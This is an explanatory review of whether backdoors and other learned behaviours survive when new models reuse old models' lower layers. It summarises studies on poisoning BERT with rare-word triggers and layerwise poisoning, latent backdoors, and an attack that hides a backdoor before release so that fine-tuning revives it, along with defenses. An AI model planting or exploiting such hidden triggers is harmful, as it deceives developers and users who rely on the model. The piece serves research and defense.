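# Do Learned Behaviors Survive When a New Model Reuses an Old Model's Lower Layers?

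## What a successor inherits and what counts as removal

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The starting weights can be random, but developers often take them from an existing model, the predecessor, to train a new one, the successor. Further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced these relationships on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They counted 61,386 base models and 243,502 fine-tuned ones in the part of the family tree they could reconstruct in February 2026.

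Starting from old weights saves a great deal of computing, but the successor begins with everything the predecessor learned, some of which may be unwelcome. For example, the predecessor may contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that occurs when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A sticker on a stop sign could be the trigger that makes a traffic-sign classifier take it for a speed-limit sign. A disposition is a learned tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain range of inputs. Developers who retrain only the upper part of a model may hope that an unwanted disposition has gone. Whether it has depends on what "gone" means, because a disposition can be gone in one of the two obvious senses but not the other.

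### Layers, heads and freezing

These networks consist of layers that run in a fixed order. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. *UpLoop* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in this way, with the output of layer 1 as the input of layer 2, and so on up to layer L.

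A stack like this can be cut at any height. Call everything below the cut *h* and everything above it *g*. For an input *x*, the lower layers produce a list of internal signals *h*(*x*), and the upper layers turn that list into the answer:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*))

The head, the last part of *g*, produces one score per category in an image classifier and one score per possible next word or word fragment in a language model. Freezing the lower layers means keeping the weights in *h* fixed while training changes those in *g*.

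Freezing layers preserves them exactly. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the bottom 18 of the 32 layers of a Llama chat model and retrained the rest. The frozen layers were bit-for-bit identical before and after retraining.

### How developers reuse old weights

The simplest method is to discard the old head and train a new one on top of the unchanged lower layers. This can turn a dog-breed classifier into a mushroom classifier by training only a small fraction of the weights. The method suits models that are useful mainly for their internal signals, such as those with embedding or classification heads. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image.) *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with these heads accounted for 75.2% of all Hugging Face downloads before late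 2022. Download figures don't show how people adapted those models, but replacing the head was the natural choice.

A developer can also retrain the last few layers along with the head, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make image classifiers forget. In text search, *FARM* (2026) freezes layers 0 to 11 of a 24-layer encoder and trains layers 12 to 23. This version scored 85% on a retrieval measure with 18% of its weights trainable, compared with 83% when all of them were trainable.

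Developers of large language models more often let training change all the layers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model with about a trillion weights. Cursor first continued the original style of training, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), that second stage updated "the full parameter set", meaning every weight. Only some extra prediction layers, which speed up the output, started from scratch.

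Developers start from someone else's model mostly to save money. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic-language system built on Google's Gemma-3-27B, estimates that training a competitive model of that size from scratch would take 10²³ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far beyond the project's budget. Companies with much larger budgets seem to reuse weights too. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* described it as the first base model OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released five other GPT-5 series models in between, which suggests but doesn't prove that those five were built on older weights.

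Adapters are the other common choice. Wei and colleagues counted 270,177 of them, more than the ordinary fine-tuned models. An adapter leaves the old weights alone and adds small trainable pieces beside them. In the most popular version, LoRA, a weight matrix *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)·*BA*

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their width and α sets the size of the change. Training touches only *B* and *A*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a width of 16, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works this out as 131,000 trained numbers in place of 16.8 million.

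Calling the old weights in this setup frozen can be misleading. The LoRA runs in *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), for example, put adapters on seven weight matrices in every block of the network. The stored *W* stays the same, but the lower layers compute with *W*′, so their signals change from the bottom of the stack up. An adapter of this sort doesn't preserve *h* while it is attached, but removing it restores the predecessor completely.

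Developers also start large models from smaller trained ones, a practice that *Reversible Foundations* (2026) calls "increasingly common." The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training 14 layers and then stacking two copies of them as the starting point for LongCat-Flash, a large Chinese language model with 28 layers. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) compares several methods, which treat the copied layers differently, on a 32-layer Llama model. SOLAR takes the bottom 24 layers, puts the top 24 above them, and trains all 48. LLaMA PRO inserts copied layers among the original ones and trains only the copies. It first sets the copies' output matrices to zero, so before training begins the larger model computes exactly the same function as the smaller one and has the same dispositions.

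Language-model developers seem to strictly freeze the lower half only in exceptional cases, though the evidence is patchy. Cao and colleagues come close. Their method adds new layers only in the top half and trains only those layers in the first stage, which leaves the bottom half unchanged, but the second stage updates the entire model. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes an optional mode that leaves the lowest layers untouched to make training faster, but its recommended default chooses layers by an importance score rather than by their position in the network.

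The main evidence on the other side is *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes freezing part of the stack as the mainstream approach among small and medium-sized teams building specialist models. Its experiment gives such teams little reason to freeze the lower part. On a Chinese exam benchmark, a small Qwen model averaged 25.4 with its lower half frozen, 26.6 with everything trainable and 29.4 with its upper half frozen. The exam has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25. The first two scores are close to that, which makes the results weak support for any general rule about which half to freeze. Nobody seems to have counted how often teams freeze layers, and the Hugging Face category "fine-tuned" covers a model whatever share of its layers changed.

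Strict freezing is still the best starting point because it is the only arrangement where part of the answer follows from the formula alone.

### Expression and retained information

A disposition is expressed when it shows in the model's outputs. The weights or activations can retain information about a behavior whether or not it reaches the outputs, so retention and expression need different tests.

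Suppose a developer freezes *h* and retrains *g* for any length of time on any data. The list *h*(*x*) stays the same for every possible input *x*, so anything someone could work out from it before the retraining, they can still work out afterwards. If the lower layers compute a signal that marks the trigger, retraining *g* cannot remove that signal, however well the successor behaves.

Researchers often test what a model's internal signals contain by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them. At the boundary between frozen and retrained layers, a probe gives the same result for predecessor and successor because its inputs are identical. That result shows what information is available to the upper layers, but not whether they use it.

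The lower layers produce a list of numbers, which affects the model's behavior only when later layers turn it into an answer. If the lower layers still detect a backdoor's trigger but that signal has no effect on the new upper layers' answer to any input, the successor contains a working trigger detector but does not have the backdoor in the ordinary sense. More training might reconnect the detector. Researchers sometimes retrain a model briefly to see how fast a lost behavior returns, which is called a relearning test.

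Which of the two kinds of removal matters depends on the risk. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers mainly needs to know that no input will trigger the hidden behavior. Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights has to consider whether strangers could restore it.

### An example with two signals

A small spam filter makes the distinction concrete. Its frozen lower layers output two numbers. One is *a*, the evidence that a message is spam, which runs from about −4 to 4. The other is *t*, which is 1 if the message contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The filter blocks any message with a score above zero, and the old head computes the score as

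*a* − 5*t*

The phrase is a backdoor. A blatant spam message with *a* = 3 scores 3, and the filter blocks it. Adding the phrase lowers the score to −2, so the filter lets the message through.

Now a developer retrains the head on new messages. Write *w* for the weight on *t*, which starts at −5. The usual training method converts the score into a probability *p* that the message is spam, compares it with the correct label *y* (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail), and shifts each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows. For *w* the gradient is

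(*p* − *y*)·*t*

If the odd phrase never occurs in the new data, *t* is always 0, so the gradient for *w* is also 0, however wrong the predictions are and however long training lasts. The weight on *a* may change a good deal, but *w* stays at −5 and the backdoor keeps its full strength. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor, because a filter with *w* = −5 and a filter with *w* = 0 give identical scores on messages without the phrase.

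Suppose the developer discards the old head and starts a new one from small random weights. Then *w* might begin at 0.02, and with no gradient it stays there. The spam message with the phrase now scores about 3.02, so the filter blocks it. The backdoor no longer affects the output because the reset replaced the old weight; the head learned nothing about the phrase from the new data.

The result is different if the new data include correctly labelled messages with the phrase. If the old head is trained on the spam message with *a* = 3, its score of −2 gives a probability of 0.12. The label is 1, so the gradient is −0.88, and a step size of 0.1 raises *w* from −5 to about −4.91. Further examples move *w* closer to zero. It settles near zero if the phrase appears in both legitimate mail and spam and doesn't help tell them apart. If every message with the phrase were spam, *w* would become positive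 and the phrase would count towards blocking a message.

Even then, the lower layers still output *t*. Anyone who sets *w* back to −5 has the whole backdoor again, with one number changed.

Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks each trainable weight by a small fraction at every step, whether or not it has a gradient. When fine-tuning a language model, this shrinks an unused weight of −5 very slowly. *What Should We Freeze?* uses a decay setting of 0.01 with step sizes that include 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives the fraction lost per step, one part in two million. After 10,000 steps the weight would be −4.975, and it would take about 1.4 million steps to halve. Small image classifiers often train with much larger steps. A typical step size of 0.1 and decay of 0.0005 would halve an unused weight in about 14,000 steps, so a long retraining run could weaken a backdoor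 of this kind. Decay in the head doesn't change the frozen layers, though, so *t* would remain.

The example makes the new head's task easier by supplying *a* and *t* as separate numbers. Suppose the lower layers had already mixed them and passed up only *u* = *a* − 5*t*. On data without the phrase, *u* equals *a*, so a new head would learn to rely on it. The backdoor would then work at full strength, even though the head had never been trained on it. Correctly labeled examples wouldn't fix this either, because a score of −2 could come from an innocent message or from spam with the phrase, and the head couldn't distinguish them. Real networks pass up hundreds or thousands of signals, with the trigger probably separate in some and mixed into others, so finding out whether a new head removes a given backdoor requires an experiment.

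When training can change every layer, as it usually can in language models, the proof that *t* survives no longer applies because *h* itself can change. But *t* may still survive. Many networks contain units that output zero unless their input passes a threshold. If a unit that detects the trigger outputs zero on all the new data, the gradient is zero for the weights leading into and out of it, so training doesn't change them. Changes in lower layers could still break the detector by altering its inputs, but only as a side effect.

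### The clean control

If a tester sends the spam filter with the retrained head a thousand spam messages that contain the phrase, and the filter lets 30 through, is the backdoor gone?

The tester can't tell from this number alone whether the backdoor survived, because no filter catches everything. To find out how many would get through without a backdoor, the tester needs a clean control, a comparison model built from a base that never learned the behavior. The control should have the same design and go through the same retraining, with the same layers frozen and the same data. If it also lets about 30 through, the phrase has no leftover effect that the test can detect. If it lets 5 through, something has survived. The tester therefore can't claim that the behavior is absent without comparing the two models.

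The comparison matters at least as much for retained information, because it is easy to find information in a model and misidentify which stage of training put it there. Lee and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal signals of chat models. These models had all been through alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is a coin toss. The scores were 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned models and 0.907 to 0.944 for three of the base models they came from, which had not been through alignment. Because nearly all of the separation was present before alignment, Lee and colleagues credit it to the original pretraining rather than to alignment.

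The same could be true of *t*. Lower layers respond to many kinds of phrases, and those of a filter that was never attacked might well contain a signal for this one. If so, the attack added only the −5, and finding *t* in the successor would not be evidence of the attack.

A clean control is easy to make for a small classifier, because a researcher can train the base twice, once with the unwanted behavior and once without. Most researchers cannot train a second base for a large language model, which would take 10²³ operations or more at Fanar's scale. They tend to use the closest available model instead, as Lee and colleagues did with the unaligned base models. Such a model differs from the one under test in everything the later training taught, not just the behavior of interest, so the comparison is less controlled.

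It can be hard to tell which models are related. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and it cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. When developers name a parent, the site doesn't verify it. A base model that appears unrelated may therefore have started from the same weights as the model it is meant to be a control for.

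## Hidden triggers in reused layers

Since at least 2017, researchers have tested whether newly trained upper layers react to a trigger that the frozen layers below them can still detect. They plant a backdoor in a model, reuse some of its layers in a new model trained on clean data, and then give the new model inputs containing the trigger.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They also trained it on copies of the images that had a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign and a random wrong label. The network got 86.4% of ordinary signs right, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. Guessing among three categories would get about 33% right, so the network must still have recognized the signs with the square to be wrong so consistently.

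Gu and colleagues then simulated a customer who downloads this network to build a classifier for five categories of Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, the lower layers that detect visual patterns, and retrained all three fully connected layers above them from scratch on clean Swedish images. They built a control in the same way from a network trained on clean images of American signs.

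| Swedish classifier built on | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored successor's score by 13.3 points. The control also lost 2.5 points, perhaps because a sticker hides part of the sign, which leaves about 11 points for the backdoor. The control's loss was much larger in some categories. On warning signs, the backdoored successor lost 22.6 points and the control lost 17.3, which leaves only about 5 points for the backdoor.

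The successor inherited a loss of accuracy, a much weaker effect than the original backdoor could produce. Gu and colleagues had also made American networks that read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time, but they used the random-label version for the Swedish test. Someone with a yellow Post-it could therefore make the Swedish classifier less reliable, but the experiment gives no reason to think they could choose which wrong label it gave.

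In the American network, three groups of neurons in the top convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. The same neurons fired in the Swedish network when the input was a Swedish sign with the trigger, which is roughly what one would expect, since those layers were unchanged. The reaction of the new upper layers is more surprising, because their training data didn't contain the trigger.

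Random starting weights may explain it. In the previous section's spam filter, the single leftover weight on the unseen phrase was too small to matter. Here each trigger neuron feeds 4,096 units in the next layer. If the weights on those connections also stayed near their starting values, they would all add noise to the scores when the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their next experiment fits it.

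They multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor *k* before building the Swedish classifier, to make the neurons respond more strongly. With *k* = 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on images with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary ones. With *k* = 100, it fell to 30.8% and 59.4%. The gap between the two kinds of image grew from 13 points to 28 by *k* = 50 and then stayed about the same, so amplification beyond that mostly lowered accuracy on both. The drop on ordinary images suggests that these neurons are somewhat active even without the trigger.

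The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average accuracy drop of 25%, which people often quote as the effect of transfer. The figure seems to describe an amplified version of the attack, since accuracy in that version was 45.1%, about 25 points below the control's 70.2%. Plain reuse of the layers lowered accuracy by less than half as much.

### A backdoor that faded with one new layer

A later experiment seems to show the opposite. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, studied split learning, which lets several parties train one network without sharing their data. Each client runs the lowest layers on its own data and sends the outputs to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The attacker controlled the server and had no access to the clients' images.

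Most of these attacks failed, but the best one made the network classify every MNIST image (a handwritten digit) containing a certain patch of 8 by 8 pixels as "0". Tajalli and colleagues then joined the two halves of the network, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on clean data. After this, the patch produced the attacker's answer 57.41% of the time when the new data were digits again, 0.25% when they were handwritten letters, and 3.2% when they were pictures of clothing.

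Tajalli and colleagues conclude that the backdoor isn't robust enough to survive transfer. That seems too strong for the digits, where a trigger that works 57% of the time is still a serious problem. But the experiment has no clean network as a control, so it's hard to know how much of that 57% comes from the backdoor. The patch covers about 8% of the image and might make a clean network misclassify it too.

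The low success rates for letters and clothing do not show whether the patch still had an effect. "Success" still meant that the network chose the first category on the list, which was now a letter or a garment. Retraining had given that output a new meaning, and nothing in the frozen layers connected the patch to it. The success rate would therefore be close to zero whether the patch had no effect or made the network call every letter a J. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy on images with the patch, but Tajalli and colleagues report the successors' accuracy only on clean images.

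So the two results may not conflict. A trigger can disturb a new head without forcing any particular answer, and a test that counts only one particular wrong answer will miss this. The attacks also differed in where they could act. Tajalli's attacker couldn't modify the clients' layers directly, so much of the link from patch to "0" may have been in the final layer, which retraining changed.

### Tying the trigger to internal signals

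A new head can inherit a specific wrong answer if the lower layers already represent the trigger and the attacker's target class in similar ways. The spam filter with mixed signals had this problem. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) built such attacks for image classifiers in *Regula Sub-rosa* and called them latent backdoors.

Suppose an attacker expects someone to build a face-recognition system that will include a certain politician. The attacker publishes a predecessor that recognizes only celebrities, but adjusts its lower layers so that any face with a small patterned square in the corner produces nearly the same internal signals as a photo of the politician:

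*h*(any face with the square) ≈ *h*(photo of the politician)

The predecessor has no output for the politician, so scanning its categories for a backdoor finds nothing. A developer then downloads the predecessor, freezes the lower layers, and completes the backdoor by training a new head on clean photos that include the politician. Any head that learns to recognize the politician from *h* will also label faces with the square as the politician, because it receives almost the same numbers in both cases.

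Yao and colleagues tried this on four tasks, retraining only the top one or two layers of each successor. The trigger worked on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on 100% of traffic signs, faces and irises. The successors classified ordinary images about as accurately as successors of a clean predecessor, except on faces, where accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. The attacker needed no more than 50 images of the target. With a single image, average success ranged from 46.6% on digits to 92.4% on faces.

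The main results don't include how often the same square fools a successor built on a clean predecessor. This matters because the attacker designs the square's pattern by computer before changing any weights, and some patterns can fool clean networks. The designed pattern clearly helps the attack, since success on traffic signs stayed below 20% when Yao and colleagues planted random patterns instead. Still, the square seems unlikely to fool a clean successor nearly 100% of the time on all four tasks.

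These backdoors also sit fairly high in the network. In the 16-layer face-recognition model, the lowest layer where the attack worked well was the fourteenth. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker with more data and computing power could target lower layers. For now, retraining a few extra layers is likely to disturb the backdoor. Of the four defenses they tested, only this one worked, and it may reduce accuracy. The attack therefore relies on developers freezing the recommended layers. That was reasonable to expect in 2019, when tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer.

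### When fine-tuning changes every layer

Developers usually fine-tune all of a language model's weights, so an attacker can't count on any layer staying the same. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and then fine-tuned every weight on clean data.

Kurita and colleagues used rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. In the main test, the successor judged whether sentences from SST-2, a dataset of movie reviews, were positive or negative. They measured the label flip rate, the share of negative sentences that the model calls positive once they contain a trigger. A clean BERT scored 4.2% because of ordinary mistakes. The poisoned models scored 100% in most settings, while their accuracy on sentences without triggers stayed close to normal.

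Rare strings like "cf" work well as triggers because they almost never appear in the fine-tuning data, so their embeddings barely change. Real names can work too. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and again reached 100%.

The layers above the embeddings do change, and larger changes weaken the backdoor. Raising the step size from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ cut the flip rate of the strongest attack from 100% to 65%, while accuracy fell by about two points. Adding weight decay had no effect. Kurita and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a step size just below the point where training breaks down could be a defense.

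Li, Song and colleagues (2021) set out to defeat that defense in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. They reasoned that earlier attacks trained the backdoor through the top layer's output, so most of it ended up in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. Their method trains the output of every layer, including the lowest, to predict the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

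They compared it with two older methods. One, which follows Gu and colleagues, only trains on poisoned examples. The other, RIPPLe, from Kurita and colleagues, is also designed to keep the poisoning from conflicting with the later fine-tuning. The table gives label flip rates after fine-tuning all layers on clean data. IMDB is another set of movie reviews, and Lingspam and Enron are email collections for training spam filters.

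| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned with | Clean BERT | Simple poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
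| Enron | Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The first row shows the main result, that simple poisoning barely beats a clean model while the layerwise backdoor still flips more than half the labels. But Li and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁴ for the movie reviews, although they give the normal range for BERT as 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, all three methods worked, and the older ones fell below 50% only at around 7 × 10⁻⁵. At ordinary settings, it may therefore matter little which layers hold the backdoor, because fine-tuning won't reliably remove it from any of them.

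The comparison also leaves out the strongest attack by Kurita and colleagues, which gives the trigger words new embeddings based on words associated with the target label. In Kurita and colleagues' tests with larger steps and smaller batches, this raised the flip rate on SST-2 from 50.5% to 63.1%. Li and colleagues considered it unfair to compare their method with this attack because the attack edits embeddings directly. Including it would probably reduce their method's lead.

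The layerwise method did poorly when the attacker had only SST-2 and the victim fine-tuned on IMDB. Its flip rate was 15.0%, too close to a clean model's 8.6% to make a usable backdoor. Text length explains much of this, because each text contained a single trigger, and SST-2 sentences average 10 words while IMDB reviews average 230. With ten triggers per review, the rate rose to 55.7%, compared with 37.0% for simple poisoning.

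Spam filters gave mixed results. On Lingspam, all three backdoors survived when the attacker had the right data, so planting the trigger in lower layers brought no advantage. On Enron, after poisoning with Lingspam, all three practically disappeared. Kurita and colleagues had also found spam detection the hardest task to attack, and suspected that spam contains such obvious clues that one odd word can't outweigh them. Li and colleagues did much better there with a trigger of two words that must appear together, which raised the last figure in the table from 2.4% to 32.2%. They hadn't expected this, and could only guess that learning the combination creates a connection that is harder to erase.

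#### How far does each layer move?

Li and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that "fine-tuning only shifts the top layers". If that were generally true, anything stored in a model's lower layers, not just backdoors, would tend to survive fine-tuning.

First, the researchers took a poisoned and fine-tuned model and used the signals from each layer in turn to classify sentences. The trigger still flipped the label in the lower layers, and the effect faded only in the top few. Second, they compared the signals for a sentence containing the trigger with those for the same sentence containing a harmless rare string instead. The signals differed from the first layers upward in the layerwise model, but barely differed in the lower layers of a model poisoned with RIPPLe.

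Both tests show that the lower layers retained information about the trigger. Neither measures how much the weights changed. A direct measurement would compare each layer's weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, for example as

‖*W*(after) − *W*(before)‖ / ‖*W*(before)‖

and would include ordinary models as well as poisoned ones. The poisoned model is an odd case because the attack had already trained every layer to classify movie reviews. When fine-tuning continued on the same task, the lower layers had little left to learn. An ordinary BERT, or a model moving to a very different task, might change more at the bottom.

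Experiments on image classifiers show that backdoors can fade when all the layers are trainable. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned training data weakened gradually, while one the attacker had made by editing weights directly disappeared after one pass through the new data. The new images were clean, so the networks weren't being trained to ignore the trigger. The backdoors seem to have broken as a side effect of learning Belgian signs.

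Bober-Irizar and colleagues reset all the weights in these backdoored networks and trained them on a new task. Only the backdoor from their own attack survived. With the other attacks, the trigger affected the retrained networks no more than a network that had never had a backdoor. Their attack changes the code that defines the network's structure, adding a connection that carries the signal from a checkerboard detector at the input to a later layer. A developer who discards a predecessor's weights but copies its code can still inherit this kind of backdoor.

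### Defenses for reused encoders

Much of the recent work concerns encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding to which other developers can add their own heads. The publisher of an encoder may not know it contains a backdoor. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes some attackers who modify an encoder's weights directly and others who only add poisoned images to data that someone else will train on.

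In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five such attacks on developers who have the resources to train only a head. With a clean dataset and no defense, two of the attacks worked 80% to 99.6% of the time. The other three ranged from 6.5% to 58.5%. Some of the lower figures may mostly reflect the classifier's ordinary mistakes. In one test the trigger worked 9.9% of the time, but the classifier had ten categories and got 48% of ordinary images wrong. If it spread those mistakes evenly, it would give any particular wrong answer about 5% of the time without the trigger.

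Zhang and colleagues also examined why older defenses fail in this setting. Many require either training the whole network or having a separate set of data known to be clean. Another defense, which needs neither, removes the channels (groups of neurons that detect one pattern) whose weights could most amplify a change in the input. In a poisoned encoder, these channels weren't reliably the ones that responded to the trigger, so removing them lowered accuracy along with the attack's success rate.

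Their own method identifies which parts of the encoder can be trusted. It first selects training images that fall clearly within their category at every layer of the network. It then deliberately degrades the network's accuracy by changing a small set of scaling parameters, and restores it using only the selected images while learning how much to rely on each channel. The method treats channels that contribute little to the recovery, about 10% of the total, as suspect. It resets them to random values and trains them together with the new head.

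This brought the success rate below 4% in all 17 tests of poisoned encoders. Accuracy on ordinary images rose in 13 of the tests, probably because the developer was now also training part of the encoder, but in the worst case it fell from 75.3% to 62.4%. The defense works by overwriting some of the weights in *h*, so *h* is no longer strictly frozen.

Training the entire encoder protected against older attacks. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) note that the success rate of a latent backdoor drops from 99% to 0% when the developer fine-tunes all the layers. But their new attack, published in November 2026, survives full fine-tuning with success rates of up to 97%.

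The attacker simulates what a developer might do with the encoder, picks a trigger that works on the simulated successors, and trains the encoder on the trigger and the expected task together. The attacker then trains the encoder once more to suppress the backdoor before release. Fine-tuning on clean data brings the backdoor back, raising the trigger's success rate by 57 points on average. A developer could test the released encoder with the actual trigger, find little wrong, and still end up with a backdoored successor.

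In some tests, Jin and colleagues measured a flip rate, which is stricter than the usual success rate. The success rate counts every image that gets the attacker's label when the trigger is present, including images for which that label is correct or that would have got it without the trigger. The flip rate excludes these. In one test, where the attacker wanted tissue samples labeled "no tumor", the older latent backdoor had a success rate of 57% but a flip rate of only 1.9%. The new attack had a flip rate of 71.8%.

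The attack did better on satellite images. The attacker prepared the encoder with one collection and the victim fine-tuned it on another, but the trigger still made the fine-tuned model label 87.5% of images of other scenes "parking lot", compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack of this type. However, both collections contained parking lots, and the attacker must guess the victim's task and gather similar images. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

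They tried seven defenses against the attack. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably, removed it only with a substantial loss of accuracy, or let it return after clean fine-tuning. One of the six, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. It may work less well here than it would on the Swedish traffic-sign network, because this encoder learned the trigger and the ordinary task together, so the same neurons could serve both. The seventh defense, CLIP-Inspector, found and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on CLIP, a family of models that link images with text. They did not test the method by Zhang and colleagues, so it remains unclear whether resetting the suspect channels would stop this attack.

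## Bird classifiers that stop relying on the background

Clean data did little against many of the hidden triggers in the previous section, partly because it never contained them. A developer who knows which cue a model should ignore, and has examples where that cue misleads, can do much better. In the spam filter, correctly labeled messages containing the odd phrase moved the phrase's weight towards zero. The best-known evidence that this works in real networks, with only the head retrained, comes from classifying pictures of birds.

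### The Waterbirds test

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

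A classifier that looked only at the background would be right about 95% of the time on images like these, and wrong about every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore sort the test images into four groups by bird and background, and measure the accuracy *A* in each. The lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min(*A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, *A*₄)

Each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the groups that are rare in training. Researchers also report average accuracy, but they weight each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier can still raise its average by using the background. An ordinary classifier trained by Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

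### Training a new head on balanced images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained all its layers on the skewed Waterbirds images in the usual way, then replaced the head as follows:

1. Discard the head and freeze everything below it. The frozen layers turn each image into 2,048 numbers.
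2. Take images that the network hasn't trained on, and select equally many from each of the four groups. This gives about 500 images in which the background no longer helps to predict the bird.
3. Rescale each of the 2,048 signals to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. Train a new head from scratch on these signals, minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty, λ·Σ|*w*ⱼ|, on the size of its weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because there are about four times as many weights as images.
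5. Repeat the selection and training ten times and average the resulting heads.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier stops relying on a cue that works on 95% of the images.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the same test on three other datasets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and few of the blond people in the dataset are men. In MultiNLI, it predicts how two sentences relate, and words like "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the misleading cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, the main competing method, trains the whole network while giving extra weight to whichever group has the highest error.

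| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| New head, balanced new data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| New head, balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Group DRO, whole network | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The new head roughly matches Group DRO on three of the four datasets. Four other methods that train the whole network scored between 86.7% and 89.1% on Waterbirds. The comparison with Group DRO slightly favors the new head, because it trained on images that Group DRO used only for choosing settings. When the balanced data came from the original training set instead, the new head did worse than Group DRO on every dataset, and on CivilComments it barely improved on ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers have already fitted those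 examples, so they produce different signals for them than for new ones.

They also tried a version that left the rare groups out of the first stage of training and saved them for training the head. It used the same data as Group DRO and scored 89.9%, 89.0%, 73.0% and 66.5%. On equal data, a new head is about as good as retraining everything for the images and somewhat worse for the text. A new head also has a practical advantage, since Group DRO requires a background label for every training image, while the version with new data requires labels only for the much smaller balanced set.

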